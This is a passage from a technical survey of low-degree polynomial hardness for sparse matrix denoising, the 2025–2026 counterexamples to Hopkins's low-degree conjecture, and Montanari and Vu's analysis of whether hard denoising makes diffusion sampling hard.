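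### Why the sum has to stop

Without a limit on the degree, the sum becomes E[exp(t(u·u′)²)]. This average can be enormous because the two draws can coincide up to sign, even though this almost never happens. When they do, (u·u′)² = 1 and the exponential is e^t. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, there are about e^{63,000} possible vectors u, so this event contributes about 2e^{t−63,000} to the average. The full norm therefore becomes enormous once t passes about 63,000.

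That is far below t_alg = 500,000, and even below the roughly 92,000 at which exhaustive search can recover the signal. Asymptotically, the full norm diverges at half of t_Bayes. So we can't infer from a diverging full norm whether a fast algorithm exists, or even that a slow one would succeed.

Stopping at degree D makes this contribution negligible. With t = 400,000 and D = 14 (about log n), the coincidence's probability, still about e^{−63,000}, is multiplied by roughly e^{155} instead of e^{400,000}.

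Exhaustive search can find the one vector that fits the data, but low-degree polynomials cannot. A polynomial could imitate the search by summing the d-th powers of all the candidates' scores, since high powers amplify the true candidate's high score relative to the rest. But if the scores of the e^{63,000} other candidates fluctuated independently, the true one would stand out from the total only once t^d/d! exceeded e^{63,000}, which at t = 400,000 requires a degree of nearly 15,000. Pairs of candidates that overlap only partly begin to matter at a much lower degree, of order k²/n, but the corresponding algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

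### Strong and weak detection

At t = 0.4n the advantage is bounded but not small, so the calculation rules out strong separation but not weak separation. Weak detection is easy at this signal strength. The diagonal entries of uuᵀ add up to 1, so the trace of y_t has mean t on planted data and mean 0 on noise, with standard deviation √(nt) either way. The means are therefore √(t/n) ≈ 0.63 standard deviations apart. With a cutoff halfway between them, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to about 0.75. This test is the degree-1 term of the sum, and it does not locate the nonzero entries. The advantage vanishes only when t/n tends to zero.

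A diverging advantage does not guarantee that detection is possible. Kunisky and colleagues take a problem that polynomials solve easily and replace the planted data with pure noise half the time. The advantage still diverges, but no test can achieve strong detection. Rare events in the planted distribution can have the same effect. To prove a lower bound in such cases, researchers exclude the rare event and then bound the advantage for the remaining planted data.

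A bounded advantage rules out separation by means and variances, but comparing a polynomial with a cutoff might still give a reliable test, even if occasional huge values inflate the polynomial's variance. Kunisky and colleagues exclude such tests only if their false-alarm probability is extremely small. Wein knows of no natural problem where the distinction matters, but lists it among the open questions.

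### Low-degree estimation

A diffusion sampler needs an estimate of the signal, and detection results give only indirect evidence about estimation. If an algorithm recovers the signal, one can usually detect the signal by checking the algorithm's answer, so hardness of detection suggests hardness of recovery. But nobody knows how to turn a bound on the advantage into a bound on the error of polynomial estimators. And when detection is easy, detection results give no evidence that recovery is hard.

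Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, therefore study the estimation error directly. For a single unknown x, such as one entry of the signal matrix, they define

MMSE(D) = min E[(f(Y) − x)²],

where the minimum is over polynomials f of degree at most D. At D = 0 this is the error of the constant guess E[x]. The error of the posterior mean is a lower bound for every D. Minimising the error is equivalent to maximising a correlation, because

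MMSE(D) = E[x²] − Corr(D)², with Corr(D) = max E[f(Y) x] / √E[f(Y)²].

Corr(D) resembles the advantage, but its denominator is an average over planted data, whose entries depend on one another through the signal. Hermite polynomials are correlated under this distribution, so an exact formula would require the inverse of a huge matrix that nobody can write down. For data Y = X + Z, Schramm and Wein use the inequality

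E[f(X + Z)²] ≥ E_Z[(E_X f(X + Z))²].

Averaging over the signal before squaring can only make the result smaller. It also makes the matrix triangular, so we can invert it explicitly. The inequality is nearly tight in the hard range, where the output of a low-degree polynomial hardly depends on the signal.

They apply this bound to a hidden block of positive entries, where the sum test detects the signal once t is well above n²/k². But when k is well above √n and t is below n by a factor of some fixed power of n, no polynomial of degree n^ε improves noticeably on the constant guess, for some small ε > 0. This was the first low-degree evidence that recovery can be hard where detection is easy.

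The choice of null distribution explains only part of the gap between detection and recovery. Pure noise differs from the planted data even in its mean, so Schramm and Wein also considered Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the planted data. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, ignoring constants, this raises the signal strength at which detection becomes easy from about 10,000 to about 200,000, which is still below the level needed for easy recovery.

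Their bounds locate the threshold only up to logarithmic factors, except for polynomials of very low degree. Sohn and Wein (2025), in *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials*, found the exact constants by using the randomness of both the signal and the noise to bound the denominator. For the block of positive entries with √n ≪ k ≪ n, the threshold is n/(2e) in the notation of y_t, or about 0.18n. Just below this threshold, polynomials of degree up to order k²/n fail. Above it, an iterative algorithm recovers almost the whole block. With positive entries, efficient recovery therefore starts at a signal strength e times lower than the spectral threshold of n/2.

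The result closest to the sparse denoising problem concerns the spiked Wigner model with a random vector of mean-zero entries. Below the BBP transition, which is at t = n/2 in the present notation, polynomials of degree up to n^δ, for some constant δ > 0, have asymptotically the same error as the constant guess. Above it, polynomials of degree O(log n) reduce the error by a fixed proportion. In 2017, Hopkins and Steurer had posed the problem of proving such a threshold for estimation, in one of the first papers on the low-degree method.

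Sohn and Wein keep the distribution of the entries fixed as n grows; for example, each entry might be nonzero with probability 1%. According to Kunisky and colleagues, exhaustive search succeeds in part of the range below n/2 whenever this probability is less than about 9%. Low-degree polynomials provably fail there. In Montanari and Vu's example, the fraction k/n shrinks to zero, so the theorem does not directly apply, and the evidence for n/2 comes from the detection calculation.

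These lower bounds require no unproven assumption and would hold even if P equalled NP. They also cover polynomials whose coefficients nobody could compute. For these problems, the inequality that defined a gap in denoising becomes a theorem if we replace "every polynomial-time denoiser" with "every polynomial of degree at most n^δ". However, the theorem covers only polynomials, and only their mean squared error. As Wein points out, a polynomial with a large mean squared error might still give the right answer after rounding.

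### Relations to other classes of algorithms

Some theorems extend low-degree lower bounds to algorithms that are not polynomials. In 2021, Brennan, Bresler, Hopkins, Li and Schramm proved a near-equivalence for statistical-query algorithms, which see only averages over the data. For detection from independent samples, under conditions that Wein calls reasonable, the low-degree advantage and the standard quantity for proving statistical-query lower bounds give the same predictions. Deriving low-degree hardness from statistical-query hardness requires somewhat milder conditions than the reverse.

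To treat a single matrix y_t as a list of samples, one can split it into N independent observations of the same signal, each with signal strength t/N. The low-degree and statistical-query methods of proof are equivalent, but the algorithms themselves can differ in power. For instance, estimating the largest eigenvalue of a matrix takes more samples through statistical queries than with direct access to the data. This is why statistical-query bounds give the wrong threshold for tensor PCA.

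Approximate message passing (AMP) is a family of iterative algorithms that alternate between multiplying by the data matrix and applying a simple function to each entry. Schramm and Wein note that a constant number of steps is usually close to a constant-degree polynomial, and others have since proved this in several settings. Conversely, Montanari and Wein showed that in the spiked Wigner model, no constant-degree polynomial has a smaller mean squared error than AMP. As of mid-2025, nobody had extended this result to degree log n, or proved that polynomials of that degree approximate AMP when it needs about log n steps or starts from an eigenvector.

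AMP is a less reliable guide to hardness than low-degree polynomials. For tensor PCA, it does worse than some spectral methods. For planted clique, it needs a clique of about √(n/e) vertices, while slower polynomial-time algorithms can find smaller ones. But belief propagation, a close relative of AMP, can beat low-degree polynomials at inferring the label at the root of a tree from noisy copies passed down to its leaves.

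The Franz–Parisi criterion controls the full norm by averaging exp⟨X, X′⟩ only over pairs of signals whose overlap is below a cutoff, instead of limiting the degree. In the sparse example, this directly removes the event u = ±u′. Bandeira and colleagues proved in 2022 that for signals in additive Gaussian noise, the two restrictions are closely related when the cutoff is matched to the degree. One can therefore bound the advantage without Hermite polynomials, and a version of the argument covers certain planted sparse models.

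The connection also matters for algorithms because physicists use overlaps to describe barriers that trap local search, which improves a candidate solution by small changes. For a class of problems with additive Gaussian noise, the 2022 work shows that simple local search methods, including some Markov chains, cannot do better than the low-degree threshold. For Markov chains in general, and for convex programs such as sum-of-squares, no theorem yet shows that a low-degree lower bound implies failure.

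## The low-degree conjecture and its counterexamples

A low-degree lower bound rules out only algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. Extending it to every polynomial-time algorithm requires a further assumption, which Hopkins stated precisely as a conjecture in his 2018 thesis. Apart from one early repair, the conjecture stood until counterexamples refuted it in 2025 and 2026.

### Hopkins's conjecture

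For graphs, the conjecture takes the following form. Let Q be pure noise, a random graph on n vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Let P be a planted distribution on the same graphs that meets two conditions:

- P is permutation-invariant, meaning that relabelling the vertices leaves the probability of every graph unchanged.
- For some constant c > 0 and some degree D ≥ (log n)^(1+c), the advantage Adv(D) of P over Q stays bounded as n grows.

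Suppose we draw a graph from P and, independently for each pair of vertices, with probability ε replace the entry with a fresh coin toss. Let T_εP be the resulting distribution. According to the conjecture, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time test achieves strong detection between T_εP and Q.

Hopkins's own wording, which Holmgren and Wein (2020) restate in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, is more general and covers vectors and arrays with more than two indices, real-valued entries, and any null distribution with independent entries. The required degree is slightly above the log n that spectral methods need. Hopkins also proposed a version for slower algorithms, in which bounded advantage at degree D rules out running times up to about n^D, ignoring powers of log n in the exponent.

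### Why the conjecture requires noise and symmetry

Gaussian elimination is a counterexample to the conjecture when there is no noise. Wein's standard example is a list of m equations x_i + x_j + x_k = b modulo 2 in n binary unknowns. In the planted case, a hidden assignment satisfies every equation, while in the null case each b is chosen at random. Once m is well above n, the random system has no solution, and elimination detects this in polynomial time. Low-degree polynomials fail until m is about n^(3/2). For n = 10,000, they need about a million equations, while elimination needs somewhat more than ten thousand. But if the hidden assignment violates even 1% of the equations, elimination stops working, and specialists believe the problem is hard up to n^(3/2). Wein therefore regards n^(3/2) as a "robust" threshold, which may be more meaningful than the threshold without noise.

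Lattice basis reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, is just as fragile because it needs nearly exact data. With such data, it can find a hidden vector of +1s and −1s in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space for every d up to n − 1, whereas low-degree polynomials need d well below √n.

Noise also has a mathematical purpose, which is to shrink the high-degree coefficients of the likelihood ratio. As Chen and Li (2026) explain in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, resampling multiplies every degree-d coefficient by (1 − ε)^d. With ε = 1%, a degree-10 coefficient keeps 90% of its size and a degree-1,000 coefficient keeps 0.004%. This suggests, but does not prove, that low-degree polynomials can detect whatever signal survives the noise. There are vastly more high-degree coefficients than low-degree ones, and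 together they can still carry a strong signal.

The symmetry condition excludes error-correcting codes. A code is a set of strings, called codewords, that are far enough apart that a decoder can recover a codeword from a corrupted copy. Holmgren and Wein use a binary code of length n in which any set of fewer than about n/30 positions of a random codeword is distributed like independent coin tosses. The advantage is therefore exactly zero up to a degree proportional to n. Yet an efficient decoder can distinguish a slightly corrupted codeword from a random string, because it finds the codeword closest to the corrupted one, while a random string is almost certainly far from every codeword. The decoder depends on the order of the positions, so the example violates permutation invariance.

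Holmgren and Wein also found a counterexample that meets every condition, but only for real-valued data. Each entry is a real number whose digits encode both a position in a codeword and the symbol at that position, so shuffling the entries loses no information. The positions are random, so only about 37% of them appear exactly once, and the decoder treats the rest as missing. Resampling replaces some entries but leaves every digit of the others intact. To repair the conjecture, Holmgren and Wein proposed using Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise instead, which changes every entry by replacing x with √(1−δ) x + √δ z, where z is a fresh standard Gaussian.

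In the sparse matrix example, this kind of noise only lowers the signal strength slightly. It turns y_t/√t = √t uuᵀ + Gaussian noise into √((1−δ)t) uuᵀ + Gaussian noise, which is the same model with t replaced by (1−δ)t. The repaired conjecture would therefore have implied that strong detection is hard whenever t is at least a fixed percentage below n/2.

### A hidden polynomial and a quasi-polynomial test

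In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) hid a code in a graph without breaking the symmetry. They draw a random polynomial p of degree below m over a finite field with about n elements. For each of about n/2 random field elements α, they stack the binary forms of α and p(α) into a column of about 2 log₂ n bits. The columns specify the edges between about 2 log₂ n special vertices and half of the vertices, with one column for each vertex in that half. They choose all other edges by coin toss, then randomly relabel the vertices to hide the special ones.

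A random polynomial of degree below m takes independent, uniform values at any m − 1 points. Any m − 1 edges of the graph are therefore distributed like independent coin tosses, so the advantage is exactly zero through degree m − 1. The construction allows m as large as n^(1−6ε), where ε is the noise rate.

To detect the hidden polynomial, the test guesses the special vertices and their order, then reads off the pairs (α, p(α)). A column survives the noise intact with probability (1−ε)^(2 log₂ n), which is n to a small negative power, so for very large n nearly all pairs are wrong. The Guruswami–Sudan list-decoding algorithm can still find the polynomial, because given n pairs, it finds all polynomials of degree up to m that agree with more than √(nm) of them. On pure noise, no guess leads to a polynomial that fits enough pairs.

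For n = 1,000,000, the test has to guess among about 10^240 ordered choices of the 40 special vertices. In general it takes n^O(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far fewer than the general conjecture predicts when the advantage is zero up to degree n^(1−6ε). The result refutes the general conjecture but leaves the polynomial-time version open.

Holmgren and Wein's repair does not help either. Buhai and colleagues write the code as +1s and −1s and multiply each entry by the absolute value of an independent Gaussian. The null data then become ordinary Gaussian noise. The same test still works because Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise flips only a small share of the signs.

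They also considered arrays with sides of different lengths, where the symmetry condition applies to each side separately. With two sides of length √(log n) and one of length n, trying every ordering of the short sides takes fewer steps than any fixed positive power of n, so the test runs in polynomial time. One natural extension of the conjecture to rectangular arrays was therefore already known to be false in 2025. The data in sparse PCA also form a rectangular array, since they are a list of samples with n coordinates each.

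### Tiny eigenvalues and points at the origin

If the null distribution has dependent entries, much simpler tests can beat low-degree polynomials. Buhai and colleagues draw a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 0, and in the planted case they make one eigenvalue slightly positive, by an inverse power of n. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two cases, even after adding noise drawn from the null distribution. Yet the advantage of polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) tends to zero.

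Polynomials of degree log n capture spectral methods only when one eigenvalue exceeds the rest by a constant factor. For n = 1,000,000, detecting an eigenvalue 0.1% larger than the rest would require a degree of nearly 14,000, compared with about 145 for one 10% larger.

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies a problem that statisticians had already considered for its own sake. The task is to find a low-dimensional subspace that contains some fraction of the samples, while the rest are spread over the whole space. In the simplest case, the subspace is just the origin. Each null sample is a Gaussian vector with a random overall scale, so sample lengths vary widely. In the planted case, a fraction n^(−c) of the samples is exactly zero, and the other samples follow a distribution chosen so that low-degree polynomials cannot detect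 the zeros.

The test takes n^c log n samples and checks whether any are zero. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, about nine of 920 samples are zero in the planted case and none in the null case. The search takes time linear in the size of the data. The test still works if an adversary moves every point slightly, or if null samples replace a fixed fraction of the planted ones. But the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order n^c/log n, because counting points near the origin requires a function that is large in a tiny region and small everywhere else, and a low-degree polynomial cannot have that shape.

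Hopkins's conjecture requires independent entries under the null distribution, so neither the eigenvalue test nor the search for zeros refutes it. However, researchers have often applied low-degree bounds to problems without independent entries, and both tests tolerate noise without using an error-correcting code.

### Mao's counterexample to the polynomial-time conjecture

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the version for graphs stated above. The construction uses arithmetic modulo 2 and has four steps.

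1. Fix r ≥ 3 and consider all polynomials of degree at most r in m binary variables, where m is a constant multiple of log n. They form a Reed–Muller code. Choose a subspace of them, of dimension K of order (log n)^r, in which every nonzero polynomial takes the values 0 and 1 almost equally often.

2. Pick a basis f_1, …, f_K of this subspace and n points x_1, …, x_n, and give vertex i the vector v_i = (f_1(x_i), …, f_K(x_i)). Because the polynomials are so well balanced, one can choose the points such that any L of these vectors are linearly independent, with L of order (log n)^(r−1).

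3. Draw a random symmetric K × K matrix B of 0s and 1s with zeros on the diagonal. Such a matrix represents a random alternating form. Join vertices i and j if v_iᵀ B v_j = 1.

4. Relabel the vertices at random.

Any L/2 edges touch at most L vertices, whose vectors are linearly independent. After a change of basis, the values of these edges are different entries of B, so they are independent coin tosses. The advantage is therefore zero up to degree L/2, which is at least of order (log n)², more than the conjecture requires.

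The graph as a whole is far from random, since its adjacency matrix has rank at most K modulo 2. Without noise, Gaussian elimination would detect the low rank. But each column has n entries, so resampling even 1% of the entries corrupts practically every column.

Mao's test therefore uses much shorter columns. It selects T "anchor" vertices, where T is a constant multiple of log n, and √n other vertices. For each of these other vertices, it records only the T edges to the anchors. Noise often leaves a column this short unchanged. With n = 1,000,000, 60 anchors and 1% resampling, about 550 of the 1,000 columns remain intact.

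These √n columns have only T bits each, so they are always linearly dependent, and their rank is not yet informative. To make the columns longer than √n, the test extends each one with all products of up to s of its bits, where s is another multiple of log n. For a purely random graph, the extended columns are linearly independent with probability tending to 1.

In the planted graph, each edge to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most r in the coordinates of the other vertex's hidden point, so a product of s such edges is a polynomial of degree at most rs. For suitable constants, the space of these polynomials has a smaller dimension than the number of intact columns. The intact columns are therefore linearly dependent, and they remain dependent when the corrupted columns are added. The test outputs "planted" whenever the rank is below √n.

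The elimination takes fewer than n² steps, so the test runs in O(n²) time, proportional to the size of the graph. It does not require the noise rate or the original labels. The test works only for noise rates below some small constant, but that is enough to refute the conjecture, which was that the problem is hard at every fixed rate. Mao extends the example to arrays with more indices and to Gaussian data with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. ChatGPT models helped with the proofs, and the final construction and rank argument came from several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6.

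Nobody knows how to generate the planted graphs in polynomial time from scratch, because Mao proves only that suitable points exist. A new conjecture could therefore exclude the example by requiring a planted distribution that can be sampled efficiently. That would be a weak defence, since in one version of the construction the only thing missing from an efficient sampler is a fixed string of about (log n)^r bits.

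### Codes and the standard planted models

Sparse PCA and the spiked matrix models lack the hidden algebraic code found in the graphs of Mao and of Buhai and colleagues. In the sparse matrix uuᵀ, the positions and signs of the nonzero entries of u are random.

Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, checked whether the code examples carry over to a common type of planted model, where entries at hidden positions have a mean raised by μ. The obvious attempt raises the mean wherever a codeword has a 1, which is about half of the N positions. If Nμ² grows without limit, adding up all the entries detects the signal. If Nμ² stays bounded, no test achieves strong detection, however slow. For N = 1,000,000, the change occurs around μ = 0.002. This construction therefore has no signal strength at which an efficient test succeeds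 and low-degree polynomials fail.

Choi and colleagues therefore keep the low-degree hypothesis as a working assumption only for their own models, and state that it is not a valid general principle. Their check covers one way of embedding a code and does not apply to signals with random signs, such as uuᵀ.

*Low-degree hardness rules out eigenvalue tests but not eigenvector tests* (November 2026) gives a counterexample closer to the spiked matrix models. It constructs planted matrices to compare with symmetric Gaussian noise, the null distribution in the spiked Wigner model. The low-degree advantage tends to zero, and at every noise level the eigenvalues have exactly the same distribution as those of pure noise. Yet a polynomial-time test can recognise the planted matrices from their eigenvectors, even after a small fixed amount of noise is added. These are not spiked matrices, because a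 spike λuuᵀ would raise the sum of the eigenvalues by λ on average. But the result shows that low-degree predictions can fail even when the null distribution has independent Gaussian entries.

The best argument for the old predictions is that nobody has found an efficient algorithm that contradicts them in the models for which researchers developed the method. Even the faster clique algorithms of Kunisky and Mao work by estimating signed counts of small subgraphs, which are low-degree polynomials. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not settle whether the predictions hold, because that conjecture concerns worst-case approximation and the predictions concern average-case problems.

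### What vanishing advantage provably implies

Although the general conjecture is false, a small advantage alone can still have provable consequences. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) considers distributions over n-bit strings that do not change when the positions are reordered. If the advantage over independent coin tosses tends to zero at a degree of order log n, then after a fixed amount of noise is added, no test, efficient or not, can distinguish the two distributions. This works because the symmetry puts all the useful information in the number of 1s, which low-degree polynomials capture well.

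The theorem supports the low-degree method, but in a setting where no statistical-computational gap can exist, because noisy data of this kind are either detectable by low-degree polynomials or not detectable at all. A graph has much less symmetry, since relabelling its n vertices produces only a tiny fraction of the possible rearrangements of its n(n−1)/2 vertex pairs. This weaker symmetry allows both such gaps and Mao's counterexample.

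For symmetric Gaussian matrices, Hsieh and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the advantage tends to zero at a degree of at least log n · log log n, then no signed count of a fixed connected subgraph distinguishes planted from null matrices after noise is added. They apply this to the sparse spiked Wigner model with k = n^0.4 nonzero entries and spike strength λ = n^0.3. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, λ is about 63, which is above the 16 or so that exhaustive search needs and below the 250 or so that the known efficient algorithms need. The theorem rules out triangle counts and every other count of fixed size here. Ruling out spectral methods in the same way would require subgraphs with about log n vertices, which the proof does not cover.

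Chen and Li studied a fixed graph planted at a random position in a sparse random graph with average degree c. They showed that no test at all can detect the planted graph after noise is added if the advantage tends to zero at degree D and the planted graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, is much smaller than D/log n. When c is at most 1, the result holds without the treewidth condition, provided that D grows faster than log n. For large c, they construct planted graphs whose advantage vanishes at degree (log n)² but which remain statistically detectable after noise, so some restriction on the structure is necessary.

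Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains efficiently detectable after noise is added, but leaves open how to define such structure. Buhai and colleagues doubt that any single tractable criterion can capture all efficient algorithms. They would rather prove which algorithms a low-degree bound rules out, as Hsieh and colleagues have begun to do. As of early December 2026, researchers had not agreed on a general replacement for Hopkins's conjecture.

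### Low-degree bounds as evidence

Wein's 2025 survey, written after the first of these refutations but before Mao's, describes two ways to read a low-degree bound. On the conservative reading, the bound proves that a useful class of algorithms fails, and no counterexample affects this. The ambitious reading takes the bound as a prediction that all polynomial-time algorithms fail. The main support for this prediction is that, in dozens of models Wein lists, from community detection to tensor PCA, the low-degree threshold is consistent with the best known algorithms.

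Wein considers the successes of polynomials as important as their failures, because the failure of all polynomials of degree about log n is informative if some such polynomial succeeds wherever a fast algorithm does. For a new type of problem, he recommends proving that polynomials succeed in the easy range before drawing conclusions from their failure in the hard range. Buhai and colleagues urge significant caution about new and little-explored problems, such as those in cryptography, where a low-degree bound may be the main evidence for hardness.

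Researchers also used Hopkins's conjecture for more than it covered. It concerns only detection, and as of mid-2025 nobody had proposed a precise counterpart for recovery. Denoising is a recovery problem, so its hardness never followed directly from the conjecture, even before the counterexamples were found.

The strength of the evidence now depends on the model:

| Problem | Fit with Hopkins's conditions | Main evidence apart from low-degree bounds |
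|---|---|---|
| Planted clique | Fails the noise condition, since resampling breaks up the clique | Decades of failed attempts; statistical-query and sum-of-squares lower bounds |
| Detection in the sparse spiked Wigner model | Good | Reductions from planted clique; sum-of-squares lower bounds |
| Sparse PCA from samples | Symmetry holds only in a modified form | Reductions from planted clique; statistical-query lower bounds |
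| Tensor PCA | Good | Reductions from k-XOR; sum-of-squares lower bounds |
| Denoising a sparse rank-one matrix | Not covered, because it is a recovery problem | Reductions from planted clique, up to factors smaller than any power of n |
| A new problem with no history | Varies | Often none |

Mao's result changes little in practice for the first four problems, because the belief that they are hard never depended on the general conjecture alone. For a new problem, a low-degree bound now supports only the claim that low-degree polynomials, and the methods they provably capture, will fail.

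For denoising a sparse rank-one matrix, the reductions from planted clique support a barrier roughly at n, but its exact location at n/2 rests on the low-degree calculation and on the failure of known algorithms to do better. If the true barrier were n/10, a hard range would still exist for large n whenever k is much smaller than n. At n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, however, that range would shrink from 92,000–500,000 to 92,000–100,000.

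## From a hard denoising problem to a hard sampling problem

Wherever the exact barrier lies, the existence of a hard range suggests a short argument against diffusion samplers:

1. A diffusion sampler moves in the direction of the best denoiser, m(y, t), and needs it at every signal strength t.
2. For some targets, no polynomial-time algorithm comes close to m(y, t) when t is in the hard range.
3. Therefore no polynomial-time diffusion sampler works for these targets.

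Reductions from planted clique and low-degree calculations support the second premise. The weak point is the claim that a sampler needs the best denoiser.

### Informal versions of the argument

Physicists first encountered the problem in a sampler that uses no Gaussian noise. The sampler looks for a random solution to a set of logical constraints by fixing the variables one at a time, drawing each from its distribution given the values already fixed. This produces a uniformly random solution if the probabilities are exact, but computing them exactly is intractable. *Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems through Belief Propagation-guided decimation* (Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian, 2007) analyses a version that uses quick estimates from belief propagation instead. The follow-up, *On the cavity method for decimated random constraint satisfaction problems* (2009), studies how errors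 in these estimates accumulate from step to step.

Ghio and colleagues extended this reasoning to diffusion models. They identified the signal strengths at which optimal denoising is hard for several models from statistical physics. The signal increases from zero during sampling, and they interpret any passage through the hard region as a fundamental barrier to efficient sampling. The location of this barrier changes if one reveals coordinates one by one, as autoregressive models do, instead of adding Gaussian noise. The barrier therefore depends partly on how the sampler reaches the target distribution, and they leave open which method is best.

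The sparse matrix example comes from Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*. Their target is a sparse rank-one matrix plus a very small amount of Gaussian noise. They see no computational obstacle to computing the score of this distribution, but adding enough further noise makes approximating the score as hard as planted clique.

The remark does not prove that sampling fails, but it motivates a different sampler that needs only the score of the original distribution. This sampler starts from a randomly chosen training example, takes small random steps guided by that score, and stops early. Koehler and Vuong prove that it works in polynomial time for mixtures of a fixed number of log-concave distributions, each of which has a single peak. But their time bound grows at least exponentially with the number of components. The sparse matrix target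 has one component per possible matrix, or about e^{63,000} components for n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, so the theorem does not give a polynomial-time sampler for it.

### A drift that samples correctly and denoises badly

Montanari and Vu show that the argument as stated is false. The ideal process uses m as its drift, the direction of movement at each step. But a sampler only has to end at a draw from μ, and other drifts can achieve that. Their counterexample for the sparse matrix target works as follows:

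1. Take the first matrix of random noise that the sampler generates, and look at its first row, which consists of n independent Gaussian numbers.
2. Rank these numbers by size. The ranks of the first k entries are k different random numbers between 1 and n. Use them as the positions of the nonzero entries of a vector u′.
3. Give each nonzero entry the value +1/√k or −1/√k at random. Another row of the same noise matrix can supply the signs.
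4. Use x′ = u′u′ᵀ as the drift at every later step, whatever the current value of y.

The matrix x′ has exactly the distribution μ. At time t, the sampler's state y_t is t x′ plus noise of variance t per entry, so y_t/t approaches x′ with a mean squared error of n²/t. For n = 350, this error falls to 0.01 when t is about 12 million. Running the sampler that long is unnecessary, because the drift is already an exact sample from μ.

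As a denoiser, this drift is very bad. Given a noisy version of some matrix x, it returns an unrelated matrix x′, with error

E‖x′ − x‖² = 2 − 2E[(u·u′)²] = 2 − 2/n.

Always returning the zero matrix gives an error of 1. In general, an independent draw from μ has exactly twice the error of the best constant guess.

The same trick works for any target that has an efficient sampler, because the noise can provide the random bits the sampler needs. For such targets, an efficient drift can therefore sample well even when denoising is hard. Nobody would use this drift in practice, since it already contains a sampler for μ and the diffusion adds nothing. Training wouldn't find it either, because score matching minimises the denoising error, and always returning the zero matrix gives half the error of this drift.

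To be valid, the argument must therefore either specify how the sampler obtained its drift or require more than correct outputs. Montanari and Vu do both, proving failure results for drifts that nearly minimise the score-matching error and showing that a sampler that closely follows the ideal path would provide an efficient denoiser.

### Diffusing the hidden vector

The barrier also disappears if we apply the diffusion to u instead of uuᵀ. The observation is then y_t = t u + W_t, with n entries instead of n². Every candidate u has length 1, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability is proportional to exp(y·u). Summing over the signs gives each set S of k positions a weight proportional to the product of cosh(y_i/√k) over the positions i in S. The posterior mean of entry i is therefore

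m_i(y) = (1/√k) · tanh(y_i/√k) · P(i ∈ S | y).

The last factor involves sums over all sets of k positions. But the weights are products, so we can compute these sums by going through the coordinates one at a time and keeping a running total for each set size up to k. One pass takes about nk steps. The exact denoiser is therefore efficient at every signal strength, so the problem has no hard range. Once the diffusion has produced u, a single multiplication gives uuᵀ.

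With noise on the matrix, a candidate's weight is instead exp(uᵀyu). This couples every pair of positions, so the sums no longer split up this way.

Montanari had already noted that the noisy observations need not belong to the same space as the target. He also tested a different sampling process in a case where the denoiser was hard to train. The target was a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in 128 dimensions, with weights of 70% and 30%. Small networks trained on up to 20,000 examples got the distribution along the line between the clusters clearly wrong. The best denoiser switches from one cluster to the other within a very narrow window, so a small error there can send many samples to the wrong cluster. Choosing the cluster at random first, and training a separate denoiser for each, gave a much better match. A more complex network might have done as well without this change.

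In both examples, the hidden description is easy to find. The main direction of variation in Montanari's training data separates the clusters, and the top eigenvector of a clean matrix uuᵀ is u, up to sign. Montanari and Vu warn that in general such a description can be hard to identify from data, both statistically and computationally.

The pseudorandom function of Kearns and colleagues, which no efficient learner can recover from examples, is an extreme case. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) considers "Gaussian pancakes", which look like an ordinary Gaussian except along one secret direction, where the probability is concentrated in thin layers. Anyone who knows the direction can easily sample from them, but without it, telling them apart from an ordinary Gaussian is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, even given exact samples.

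### From an accurate path to a denoiser

Montanari and Vu repair the argument by requiring the sampler to be accurate along its whole path. They assume that every possible signal has length 1 and that the drift m̂ depends only on the current position y and the time t. They compare entire simulated paths, up to a time T = θd, with the paths of the ideal process using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions, which is zero only if they agree. Suppose that this divergence is at most ε.

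We can then turn the sampler into a denoiser. Let y be a noisy observation of x at signal strength t₀.

1. Start the sampler at position y and time t₀, instead of at 0 and time 0.
2. Run it to time T with fresh noise, and divide the endpoint by T.
3. Repeat this N times from the same y, and average the results.

Each run of the ideal process would end at a draw from the posterior distribution of x given y, because the path before t₀ adds no further information. The average over many runs would therefore approach the posterior mean m(y, t₀). In the one-coordinate example, where x is +1 or −1, about 73% of runs started at y = 0.5 would end at +1 and the other 27% at −1. Their average would be 0.46, which is tanh(0.5), the best denoiser's output.

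An accurate simulation does nearly as well. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of ε between the simulated and ideal paths implies a total variation distance of at most √(ε/2). The same bound holds for the pair formed by the position at time t₀ and the endpoint, because the pair is part of the path. The denoiser differs from a complete simulation only in its starting point, which comes from a real observation, and this changes the pair's distribution by at most another √(ε/2). Averaged over observations y, the total variation distance between the denoiser's endpoint distribution and the ideal endpoint distribution given y is therefore at most √(2ε).

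Because T is finite, even the ideal endpoint is slightly blurred. Montanari and Vu add a term ε₀ for the total variation distance between the posterior and a copy blurred by Gaussian noise of variance 1/(θd), and write ε′ = √(2ε) + ε₀. Their bound on the result is

E‖m̂₊(y) − m(y, t₀)‖² ≤ 2ε′ + 2/N,

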